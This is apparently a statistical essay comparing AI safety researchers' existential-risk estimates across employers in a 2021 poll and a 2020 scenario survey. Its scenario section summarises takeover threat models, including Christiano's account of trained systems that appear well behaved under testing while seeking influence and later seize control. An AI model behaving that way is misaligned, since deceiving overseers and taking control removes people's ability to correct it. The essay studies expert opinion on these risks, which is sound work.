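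Michael Aird made a simpler forecast in the same comments. He guessed that people at MIRI would average 40% on Question 1, and that everyone else would have an average of 7% and a median of 5%. The actual averages were 70% for MIRI and 18.7% for people at the other named employers. Bensinger told him that the median for this second group was 10%, but the spreadsheet gives 12.5%.

Both readers expected MIRI's answers to stand out, but still underestimated them by many percentage points. Proportionally, they underestimated everyone else's answers by more. The first reader's forecasts imply a mean of about 12% on Question 2 for people outside MIRI who named an employer, but the actual mean was 28%. MIRI's result was only a third higher than forecast. Aird expected MIRI's mean on Question 1 to be nearly six times that of the others, and it was less than four times as high. The two readers followed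 AI safety closely, but they seem to have thought serious worry was more confined to MIRI than it was.

Another reader tried to forecast the results organisation by organisation but gave up, being too unsure which employers the respondents would come from. The same problem affected the first reader's forecast for DeepMind. That reader had expected its researchers to be tied with Open Philanthropy's as the least worried, but the poll could not confirm or refute this.

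## Whether chance, job type or missing affiliations explain the differences

With six respondents at OpenAI and five at MIRI, one or two unusual people could produce a large gap between employers by chance. A rank test estimates how easily this could happen. It compares every respondent in one group with every respondent in the other and counts the pairs in which the person from the second group gave the higher answer, with a tie counting as half. If opinion is unrelated to employer, the count should be near half the number of pairs. The test then repeatedly shuffles the answers into new groups of the same sizes. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a count at least as far from half as the real one, in either direction.

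This procedure, the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the answers. If two MIRI researchers answer 66% and 98%, and both answers are higher than every answer from OpenAI, they count equally. The test suits the 2021 poll because a few very high answers strongly affect the means.

A large p-value, such as 0.46, means only that the data would not be surprising if two groups held the same views. The same data might be equally unsurprising if their views differed greatly. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the calculation assumes there is no difference, so a p-value of 0.46 doesn't mean there is a 46% chance that the groups hold the same views.

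### OpenAI against the other employers

The table compares OpenAI's six respondents with three groups of respondents who named other employers. The pair counts show how often the person from elsewhere gave a higher answer than the person from OpenAI.

| Compared with OpenAI | People | Question 1 pairs | Question 1 p-value | Question 2 pairs | Question 2 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 30 of 30 | 0.004 | 30 of 30 | 0.004 |
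| FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy | 16 | 58 of 96 | 0.46 | 61.5 of 96 | 0.32 |
| All four | 21 | 88 of 126 | 0.14 | 91.5 of 126 | 0.10 |

On both questions, every answer from MIRI is higher than every answer from OpenAI. There are 462 ways to divide eleven answers into a group of five and a group of six, and only two separate the groups completely, one with MIRI on top and one with OpenAI on top, which gives a p-value of about 0.4%. On Question 1 the groups are only one percentage point apart, but if the two people on either side of that gap had swapped answers, the p-value would still have been only about 0.9%. The same eleven people answered both questions, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

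Chance is a poor explanation for MIRI's high numbers. The difference between the most striking pair of employers is weaker evidence if that pair was picked after looking at the data. The poll has five named employers and therefore ten possible pairs, so a cautious correction multiplies the p-value by ten, to about 4%. Even that is probably too strict, because readers of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* had predicted that MIRI would stand out before they saw any answers. On Question 2, MIRI's five answers are also all higher than those of the 22 people who named another employer. If employer made no difference, such a complete separation would occur in about one in 40,000 random assignments of the answers to employers.

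Chance could easily explain the difference between OpenAI and the other three organisations (FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy). The medians were almost the same on both questions, and when each OpenAI respondent was paired with each respondent from the other three, the OpenAI respondent gave the lower answer in only 60% to 64% of pairs. Adding MIRI lowers the p-values to 0.14 and 0.10, but only because the MIRI respondent gave the higher answer in all 30 of the added pairs.

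OpenAI's researchers may still have held different views from those at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, since a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of six and sixteen. To bring the p-value below the customary cut-off of 0.05, OpenAI's respondents would have needed to give the lower answer in about 75 of the 96 pairs.

Greenland and colleagues recommend estimating the size of a difference and its uncertainty rather than sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant". One way is to add the same number of percentage points to every OpenAI answer and run the test again. On Question 2, the two groups balance when OpenAI's answers go up by about 10 points, so the best single estimate is that people at OpenAI answered about 10 points lower. The p-value stays above 0.05 for every adjustment from about 15 points down to 28 points up, so OpenAI's researchers may have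 been anywhere from much less worried to somewhat more worried than the other sixteen. The method also assumes that the two sets of answers have a similar shape. That is doubtful here, because the sixteen fall into a low cluster and a high one, while OpenAI has no high cluster.

The more interesting difference is that seven of the sixteen people outside OpenAI gave 40% or more on Question 2, and none of the six at OpenAI did. A rank test isn't good at detecting this kind of difference. If seven high answers were spread at random among the 22 people, none would fall at OpenAI about 7% of the time. This is limited evidence that OpenAI had fewer very worried people, partly because somebody would choose a 40% threshold only after seeing the answers. Two of the seven, both at FHI, also gave lower figures, 15% and 38%, for another reading of the question. Using those figures leaves five high answers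 and raises the chance that none would fall at OpenAI to about 17%. It also raises the rank test's p-value on Question 2 from 0.32 to about 0.5.

The calculations also share an assumption that the poll doesn't meet. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, including those about how people entered the sample. Fewer than half of the poll's recipients replied, and colleagues' answers are not independent. If the three people at OpenAI who answered 30% had taken that number from the same discussion, the six answers from OpenAI would provide less information than six independent answers would.

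### Comparing people who do the same job

The mix of job types among respondents also differed by employer. Five of OpenAI's six respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, and the sixth ticked neither the technical nor the strategy box. At FHI, three ticked the technical box, four the strategy box and three neither. Both CHAI respondents were technical researchers, and none of the Open Philanthropy respondents were.

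This matters because technical and strategy researchers tended to give different answers in this poll. Excluding MIRI, the median answer to Question 2 was 30% among people who ticked only the technical box and 16.5% among those who ticked only the strategy box. The pattern was the same within FHI, where the three technical researchers averaged 35% and the four strategy researchers 22%. FHI's strategy researchers therefore pulled its average down towards OpenAI's, so comparing whole organisations may hide a difference between people who do the same work.

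The next table includes only technical researchers, with five at OpenAI and five at FHI and CHAI combined. The figures are in per cent.

| | OpenAI | FHI and CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 mean | 11 | 31 |
| Question 1 median | 10 | 20 |
| Question 2 mean | 20 | 37 |
| Question 2 median | 30 | 40 |

Among technical researchers, OpenAI is lower on all four measures, including the medians, which had shown almost no difference before. On Question 1, the mean for technical researchers at FHI and CHAI was nearly three times the mean for those at OpenAI. If job type explained OpenAI's low mean, the gap should have shrunk in this comparison, but it grew.

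Ten people are too few to establish that the gap is real. The person from FHI or CHAI gave the higher answer in 19 of the 25 pairs on Question 1 and in 18.5 on Question 2, with p-values of about 0.21 and 0.25. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold would have required 23 of 25 pairs, which means almost no overlap between the two groups' answers.

Much of the difference comes from two respondents, one at CHAI or elsewhere in Berkeley who answered 68% and 63%, and one at OpenAI who answered about 2% to both questions. Without them, the means on Question 2 are 25% for OpenAI and 30% for the others, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 5. There is no good reason to exclude either person, but a finding about two institutions shouldn't depend so heavily on two responses.

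FHI and CHAI are also combined because there were too few respondents to separate them, and their technical researchers may have had little in common beyond not working at a company. FHI's three technical researchers alone averaged 26% on Question 1 and 35% on Question 2, still above OpenAI's averages, but three people are a very small sample.

The comparison within one job type is nevertheless the best hint in the poll that safety researchers at a lab gave lower estimates than similar researchers at universities. It would be worth repeating with fifty people on each side. A more immediate difficulty is that twelve other people, more than the ten in the comparison, ticked only the technical box and left the employer field blank. Their mean answer to Question 2 was 42%.

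### The 17 people who named no employer

Some of the 17 respondents who left the employer field blank, 39% of the total, probably worked at OpenAI. If people at OpenAI left it blank at the same rate, about four did so, in addition to the six who named OpenAI. This is only a rough guess, because some of the 17 may have had no employer to name.

Among the rows with no affiliation, the three highest answers to Question 2 are 95%, 92% and 90%. If all three came from OpenAI, its mean would rise from 21% to about 45%. That is well above the 30% average for FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy together, so OpenAI would no longer have the lowest mean. If the three lowest answers (3%, 5% and 10%) came from OpenAI instead, its mean would fall to 16%.

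The median changes much less at the top end. Adding the three highest answers would raise it from 26% to 30%, while adding the three lowest would lower it to 10%. If no more than three people are missing, we can therefore be fairly confident that the typical respondent at OpenAI didn't give a very high estimate. The claim that OpenAI had few very worried researchers is much less certain, because three missing people would be enough to overturn it.

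MIRI's lead also depends on the blank rows, though less so. Adding the three blank rows with the highest estimates to OpenAI would raise the p-value for MIRI against OpenAI on Question 2 from 0.4% to about 8%. Adding only the two highest would raise it to just under 5%.

The most extreme case is unlikely, because only one of the 560 ways to choose three people from the 16 who left the field blank and gave single numbers picks the three highest. If the missing OpenAI respondents were a random three of the 16, OpenAI's mean would be about 29% on average, 8 points higher than the mean in the published rows. But there is no particular reason to think they were random. Someone at OpenAI who thought disaster was 90% likely might have been more reluctant to put the company's name next to that number than a colleague who answered 10%.

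The economist Charles Manski is associated with the method of calculating the highest and lowest possible results without guessing the missing information. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that researchers should report such ranges because an exact figure often rests on assumptions that nobody can defend. Manski separates this problem from small sample size, since a larger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't fill in missing data. If Bensinger had polled a thousand people and 39% had left out their employer, the results by employer would have been much less noisy, but the missing affiliations would have left the same doubt about them.

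The same approach works for people who never replied, at least for MIRI, where the number of recipients is known. Seventeen people there received the poll, and five named MIRI on the form, with a mean of 80% on Question 2. The mean for the whole team would be 24% if the other twelve had all answered 0%, and 94% if they had all answered 100%. That range is too wide to be very useful. On the modest assumption that none of the twelve would have answered below 30%, the highest answer at OpenAI, MIRI's mean would be at least 45%.

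Manski describes this as a trade-off between the strength of assumptions and of findings, and notes that people can agree more widely on conclusions that assume little. Most people who know MIRI would probably accept the assumption about the twelve. A similar assumption about the missing people at OpenAI, for instance that none of them was above 50%, would be much more controversial, because it assumes part of what the poll was meant to find out. Nobody can calculate the full range for OpenAI anyway, because Bensinger did not publish Barnes's guess at how many of its staff qualified.

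### People who had recently left OpenAI

The spreadsheet doesn't mark former employees, so no test can tell whether the OpenAI row describes only current staff. Suppose three of the six respondents had already left. The mean among those still at the company would be 11% if the three who answered 30% had left, and 30% if the three who gave the lowest answers had. The published mean of 21% could therefore combine two groups with quite different views, or it could describe six people who all still worked there.

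It would have been especially useful to identify the former employees. If they had been much more worried than those who stayed, that would have suggested that departures lowered the average at OpenAI. Similar answers from the two groups would have meant that the departures probably had little to do with the size of the risk. Bensinger listed those who went to Anthropic as a separate group in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, but no one else can separate their answers using the public data.

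### Selection and influence

Even if larger samples confirmed every difference between employers in the poll, they couldn't show whether people chose employers who shared their views or were persuaded by colleagues.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove a result about a closely related problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or the two may have become friends because both are thrill-seekers, in which case Ian would have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may have been about to collapse under them both. Someone who only sees them jump can't tell which explanation is right.

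The proof concerns a hidden trait that affects both whom people associate with and how they behave. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other, and an observer can't tell from the successful prediction how much of it, if any, is due to influence.

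For AI researchers, the hidden trait could be how far a person trusts abstract argument. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought this explained much of the disagreement about AI risk, since some people give theoretical arguments little weight without more direct evidence. A researcher who trusts such arguments might be drawn to MIRI's mathematical work and find its case for disaster convincing. A researcher who wants experimental evidence might prefer a lab with large models to test, and give a lower risk estimate. Estimates would then differ by employer even if colleagues never discussed risk.

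People at OpenAI might also have independently drawn the same conclusion from GPT-3, because they worked close to it before most outsiders could use it. Their agreement would then be an effect of working at OpenAI, but not of persuasion by colleagues.

For *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours spoke to people who warned that working at such a company could change someone's views simply through the influence of colleagues. 80,000 Hours accepted that colleagues might also change a person's mind with good arguments, and thought a complete reversal unlikely because the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks. These impressions suggest that employees might come to take the risk less seriously, but they don't show by how many percentage points their estimates might fall.

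High pay could counter the effect of departures on a lab's average risk estimate. 80,000 Hours notes that some employees at these companies stay longer than they think they should, because salaries are high and pay packages often reward staying. If worried researchers stay for the money, they keep the lab's average higher than it would be if they resigned.

Following the same people over time would help but might not be enough. Shalizi and Thomas's proof holds even with repeated measurements of everyone's behaviour, because the hidden trait can keep affecting people after they have met. A researcher whose worries were already fading might move to a lab for that reason and grow still less worried there. Someone comparing surveys from before and after the move would then wrongly credit the change to the new colleagues. Separating the two explanations would require measuring either what leads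 people to choose an employer or what, apart from their colleagues, shapes their estimates.

Shalizi and Thomas also mention finding a third person who is similar to the other two in the same way but can't have influenced them, and seeing how much similarity remains. For employers, people who have accepted a job at a lab but not yet started come close to this. They and the lab have already chosen each other, but they haven't spent years among its staff. If they gave about the same estimates as people who had worked there for five years, selection would be the more likely explanation. If they gave much higher estimates, either working at the lab had changed people's minds or the most worried had left, and interviews with former employees could help show which.

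## The August 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios

The 2021 poll measured how likely researchers thought a disaster was, but only a few comments described what they expected it to look like. Two people who answered 30% to Question 2 may have had different disasters in mind, and someone who answered 2% may have been very worried about a danger the question left out. Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked a larger group of researchers what form an AI catastrophe would take. They published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

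The original arguments for AI risk, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had drawn a good deal of criticism, and other researchers had since proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. The August 2020 survey was done because it was no longer clear which scenarios specialists believed in.

### Design

The three authors sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five responded, or 56%, compared with about 38% for the 2021 poll. They named twelve organisations whose staff received it, and also wrote to a number of independent researchers. Four of the twelve were FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which Bensinger would later poll as well. The other eight were:

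- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington
- Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal
- the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded
- AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, all small research or advocacy groups

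Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, as Clarke admits in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021). They improved the questions over about ten calls, each with a tester who filled in the form while thinking aloud. The testers were good at finding flaws but disagreed about how to fix them. Several times the team made a change that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked them to reverse it. This happened over whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, and the final ones weren't entirely.

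Respondents had to assume that an AI-caused existential catastrophe had happened and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible. Because these probabilities are conditional, very different answers can imply the same overall chance of a given scenario. A researcher who puts the total risk at 10% and gives war a weight of 12% implies a 1.2% chance of a catastrophe caused by war, as does one who puts the total risk at 60% and gives war 2%.

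The authors asked people not to give a weight to any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### The scenarios

The authors chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions. They called one "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The book also describes many other scenarios, and the authors later thought the name was a mistake.

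Scott Alexander, who had read the unpublished paper, suggested two ways AI ability could jump so fast in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. AI systems slightly better than people might speed up the development of their successors. Or, if a machine with an IQ of 100 costs $10,000 to build, one with an IQ of 500 might cost only $50,000.

Two more scenarios come from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay Paul Christiano wrote while working at OpenAI. He thought a surprise takeover by one malicious system was probably not how things would go wrong.

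In the more violent of his two stories, training tries a huge number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing what its trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Its score doesn't show whether it has the intended goal, and tests for good behaviour may only teach it to appear well behaved. Such systems might do useful work for a long time. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, and the disruption spreads. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating, and so many systems fail together that people cannot recover.

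Christiano found it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He also saw reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have them.

In his other story, things go wrong gradually. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals they can't, such as helping the voter work out what is true. Machine learning would make the first kind of goal far easier to achieve but help less with the second. Police forces might reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and companies might increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People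 would try to correct this with better measures, but eventually the system would be too complex for them to repair through their own reasoning. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

These three scenarios overlap. Christiano thought that if AI progressed fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world, which closely resembles the superintelligence scenario. He also expected that the slow loss of control could suddenly turn into the violent one. Under the survey's instructions, the slow scenario counted only if neither of the other two occurred. A researcher who was sure that society would drift towards measurable goals, but expected the drift to end in a violent collapse, would therefore have had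 to give the slow scenario a weight near zero.

The war scenario refers to Dafoe (2018), whose *AI Governance* describes several ways advanced AI could lead to war between great powers. It might give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power so quickly that a country attacks before its rival gets too strong. It might also make crises escalate faster than people can manage, so that a war begins by accident. The survey's scenario covered only catastrophes that people caused deliberately, for instance by using nuclear weapons, and that would not have happened without developments in AI. This fits Dafoe's preventive wars better than the accidental ones.

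For misuse, the survey referred to Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky worried that AI would speed up the invention of other extremely powerful technologies, which authoritarians or terrorists could use. He distinguished this from accidents, in which an AI system pursues a badly specified goal. Alexander's examples include new biological weapons and a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and permanently crush all dissent. The survey excluded misuse during an AI-caused war to keep the categories separate.

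The last option was "other scenarios". Some respondents described theirs in comments, but nobody had published an account of most of them. Dafoe's paper describes one danger that would probably belong here. If companies and countries repeatedly have to choose between what they value and what keeps them competitive, those that give up their values may win each time, until little of value is left. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or anyone starting a war.

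### How respondents weighted the scenarios

No scenario was a clear favourite. The median weight was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other".

Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar averages. A quarter of them gave the superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Most respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, so they had not simply divided their probability evenly among the six options, which would have put about 17% on each.

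Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also found that the answers for each scenario were, on average, between 9 and 18 percentage points from that scenario's mean. The distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. There don't seem to have been organised camps, though. When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Clarke found only weak correlations, but added that they might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

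Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die). Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise. If someone who gave war 5% would have given it 15% a week later, a gap of that size between two respondents means little. Respondents answered only once, so the survey couldn't measure how stable their answers were.

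The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios (the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two). This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is at most 37.5%, because respondents who favoured one scenario had high totals but hardly moved the median of any single scenario. The typical respondent put the other half on war, misuse and "other", although some of the unnamed scenarios under "other" may also have involved misaligned AI.

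Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. They may have stopped believing in a sudden jump to superhuman AI or, as the authors pointed out, come to think that something else would go wrong first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. A researcher might have begun with a total risk of 10% and attributed 60% of it to superintelligence, then learned about the other scenarios, raised the total to 20% and lowered superintelligence's share to 30%. The chance of a catastrophe through superintelligence would be 6% in both cases. The 69% figure also depends on respondents correctly remembering what they used to think.

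The one-hour rule may have pushed the weights up. Clarke later warned that people who have thought about a scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously, and the rule removed the guesses of those who hadn't. The six means add up to between 100% and 115%, whereas one person's weights across separate scenarios should add up to 100%. People skipping scenarios they found unconvincing could explain the excess, and so could the overlap between scenarios.

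Clarke's main regret was that the concepts were vague. Several respondents had pointed out overlaps between the scenarios, and others may have had different ideas of what a scenario included without mentioning it. If so, the team unknowingly averaged answers to different questions. The team also hadn't written down in advance how they would analyse the data. They looked for patterns after the answers came in, and had to redo their first set of conclusions when readers found them flawed. Clarke thought this justified some extra scepticism about the conclusions, though it matters less for the plain averages.

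One reader nevertheless used the weights to compare kinds of research, and concluded that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke objected that research areas don't correspond to scenarios one to one, because some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misalignment less likely. The reader replied that uncertain numbers were still worth using if nobody had better ones. That is a reasonable point, but the ranking also depended on assumptions about which research prevents which disaster, which the survey did not cover.

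In hindsight, Clarke would have asked more open-ended questions and seriously considered interviews or the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, and two of the five they considered most severe over the next five years, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power, had no scenario of their own in 2020. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual. But a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, which is very far from an existential catastrophe, so these figures can't be used to update the 2020 weights.

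The field still lacks a consolidated overview of the scenarios, according to *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review the published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

### How likely respondents thought a catastrophe was

Respondents also estimated the total risk. The published summary omits these estimates, but Clarke gave them as percentages in a comment on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

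| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10 | 23 |
| Within 50 years | 5 | 12 |
| At any time, without further work by the community concerned | 25 | 32 |

Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The median for any time is well below the medians of 20% and 30% in the 2021 poll, probably because of some combination of differences in wording, answer options and sample. One researcher later recalled taking a survey of this kind in August 2020, apparently this one, and feeling uneasy about answering 65% when well-regarded colleagues might say 10%, but did so anyway.

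The survey's fifty-year period ended in 2070, as did the period in Joe Carlsmith's draft report, and its median of 5% matches Carlsmith's original estimate. But the two figures cover different risks, since Carlsmith counted only misaligned, power-seeking AI, whereas the survey also included war, misuse and everything else.

Alexander overlooked this difference when he concluded that people who work on aligning AI mostly saw about a 10% chance of unaligned AI causing human extinction. The 10% covers every kind of AI-caused existential catastrophe, including those that people survive. Multiplying it by the median weight of 50% for the misalignment scenarios gives about 5% for catastrophe from misalignment, though the product of two medians is only a rough guide to what respondents believed.

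The definition was broader still, counting a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because nobody had built an AI system able to prevent it. Clarke confirmed that the authors meant to include such cases, but conceded that the instructions should have said so and that respondents may not have understood it that way. Another reader objected to combining the dangers of too much AI and too little, since the remedies are so different. Clarke answered that the survey was about what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

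The last row of the table gives the estimated risk if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or "rationality" put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and the rationality community grew up around forums such as LessWrong. Many respondents probably belonged to one of these overlapping groups, and so were estimating the value of their own community's work. The median estimates imply that this work would reduce the risk from 25% to 10%. The means imply a proportionally much smaller reduction, from 32% to 23%. The question removed only this community's future efforts and assumed that governments and other researchers would carry on as before, so the 25% is not, as Alexander describes it, the risk without a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

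### What the survey shows about employers

The authors published no results by employer. Shortly before the summary appeared, Clarke wrote that the full results would come out that week, but the summary was an abbreviated version. The rest was available on request and might be published later. No fuller version seems to have followed. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. The authors had promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw answers, and they took a while to settle which statistics everyone was willing to make public.

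A breakdown by organisation might not have been very informative anyway. Only 43 of the 75 respondents stated an affiliation, an average of fewer than four for each of the twelve organisations. Averages for groups that small would have been unreliable and might have revealed individual answers.

OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not included in the August 2020 survey. Bensinger wrote in the comments on his own poll that neither lab had received the survey, though he had read only a few paragraphs of the paper. The published list of organisations names neither. The list follows the word "including", so it may be incomplete, but it is unlikely to omit the two best-known employers in the field while naming several much smaller ones. A lab employee with a second affiliation, for instance at FHI, could still have been among the 135.

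Christiano was at OpenAI when he wrote the essay behind two of the survey's five scenarios. The survey also drew on ideas from Bostrom and Dafoe, who were at FHI, and Karnofsky, who was at Open Philanthropy. All three organisations were among the six in Bensinger's poll.

MIRI's researchers gave by far the highest estimates in 2021, but only one of the 43 people who stated an affiliation in this survey worked there (2%, compared with 19% in the 2021 poll). Others from MIRI may be among the 32 who stated none. The survey therefore can't show whether MIRI's researchers expected a different kind of catastrophe from everyone else or thought the same kinds were more likely.

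Alexander's description of the unpublished paper comes closest to a comparison of groups. People who worked on policy gave slightly more weight to war and misuse, while technical people gave slightly more to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Alexander had trouble reading the graphs but thought the difference was about 10% versus 15%. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, five points of weight amount to half a percentage point of risk. The difference is also small compared with the disagreement among all respondents, since the middle half of the weights for superintelligence alone spanned 15 points.

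Even so, it may help explain why strategy researchers looked much less worried than technical researchers in the 2021 poll. Outside MIRI, the median answer to Question 2 was 30% among technical researchers and 16.5% among strategy researchers. But Question 2 covered only AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. Suppose a technical and a strategy researcher both put the total risk from AI at 40%. If the technical researcher assigns 15% of that risk to each of the three misalignment scenarios and the strategy researcher assigns 10% to each, they would answer Question 2 with 18% and 12%, despite agreeing on the total risk. Alexander's figures are too rough, and the gap in the 2021 poll too large, for this to be the whole explanation.

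The same problem affects the comparison between OpenAI and other employers. OpenAI's six respondents had the lowest mean on both of Bensinger's questions, but neither question covered the total risk from AI. Someone at OpenAI who saw a 10% chance of disaster from misaligned AI might have seen another 20% chance of disaster from war or people misusing the company's technology. In the 2020 sample, the typical respondent put half of the total weight outside the three misalignment scenarios. Someone would have had to send the 2020 questions to OpenAI and DeepMind to learn whether people there did the same.

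## How wording, answer options and sample moved the estimates

Question 2 in the 2021 poll drew higher estimates than the 2020 scenario survey, even though it covered a narrower risk. A researcher's estimate of the total existential risk from AI should be at least as high as their estimate for misaligned AI alone, because the total also includes war, misuse and other causes. Question 2 covered only AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended, and the median answer was 30%, with a mean of 40%. The 2020 survey covered every kind of AI-caused existential catastrophe, and the median answer was 10%, with a mean of 23%.

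Clarke, who posted the 2020 figures under Bensinger's results, noted that the 2020 figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, was also confused, because Bensinger's results were about fourth highest among roughly 15 estimates. Aird had expected the average of 44 people to be near the middle, since most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. He suggested several causes but thought none likely to explain a difference of this size and direction. One was that many older estimates covered only the next hundred years or so. That can't explain the gap between these two surveys, because both medians are for catastrophe at any time.

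### Chance and the mix of employers

Aird and Clarke both mentioned random noise. If the 2021 respondents came from a population with a median of 10%, no more than half of that population would answer above 10%. But 34 of the 43 people who gave a single number for Question 2 did, which would happen in about one in 12,000 polls of this size. This calculation overstates the evidence against noise, because the 10% is itself an estimate from at most 75 people. But even if the true median were 15%, less than 1% of polls this size would have as many answers above it as Bensinger's did (30 of 43).

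MIRI's share of the sample matters more. Of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, 5 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. On Question 2, the five had a mean of 80% and the other 22 had a mean of 27.8%, which gives about 37% for all 27. If only 1 in 43 had come from MIRI, the mean would have been

(1 × 80 + 42 × 27.8) / 43 ≈ 29%.

That is still above the 23% in the 2020 survey, but it closes more than half of the gap. Aird had guessed in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* that about a quarter of respondents would come from MIRI and that this would give its views too much weight.

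The median hardly changes, though, falling from 30% for the 27 people to 26% without anyone from MIRI, which is still more than twice the 2020 median of 10%.

OpenAI and DeepMind probably did not receive the 2020 survey, which makes the difference between the two surveys harder to explain. OpenAI's respondents had the lowest mean in the 2021 poll, so leaving them out raises the average. The 16 people at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy had a mean of 30% on Question 2, and adding MIRI as 1 in 43 respondents raises it to about 32%. Comparing OpenAI's answers directly with those from 2020 would also be a mistake, because the result depends on the measure. OpenAI's researchers seem slightly less worried than the 2020 respondents by their mean of 21%, but much more worried by their median of 26%.

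Bensinger thought the 2020 sample contained fewer AI researchers and more people from small groups or from organisations with other priorities, which could explain part of the difference in medians. The ten people in his own poll who ticked only the strategy box had a median of 16.5% on Question 2. A sample made up entirely of such people would still have had a median above 10%, and the 2020 sample also included technical researchers.

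### Who received the surveys, and from whom

In 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of that research. He guessed that his criterion let in more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting the risk, while theirs let in more people who had spent a day on a careful estimate but mainly worked on something else, such as biological risks.

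*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes its recipients as prominent researchers at leading organisations. But a researcher who had apparently taken it thought it had gone to a broader group than Bensinger's survey had. The same researcher thought that people with less expertise tend to defer to what they believe is the expert consensus.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers, found that those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. If the same is true of safety researchers, the 2020 criterion, which was based on having thought about the risk, should have raised the estimates rather than lowered them.

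The 2020 survey was also much longer than Bensinger's. He speculated that his short form had attracted people who were busier, lazier or less interested in the topic. However, 56% of recipients answered the long survey and only 38% the short one, and there is no clear reason why busy people would be more worried.

The lower response rate in 2021 leaves more room for selection bias. Suppose less worried people tended to ignore the poll, and the median among everyone who received it was 10%. Then about 50 of the 73 people who didn't reply (68%) would have answered 10% or less on Question 2, compared with 9 of the 43 who did reply (21%). Such a large difference is possible but would be surprising among colleagues who worked on the same topics.

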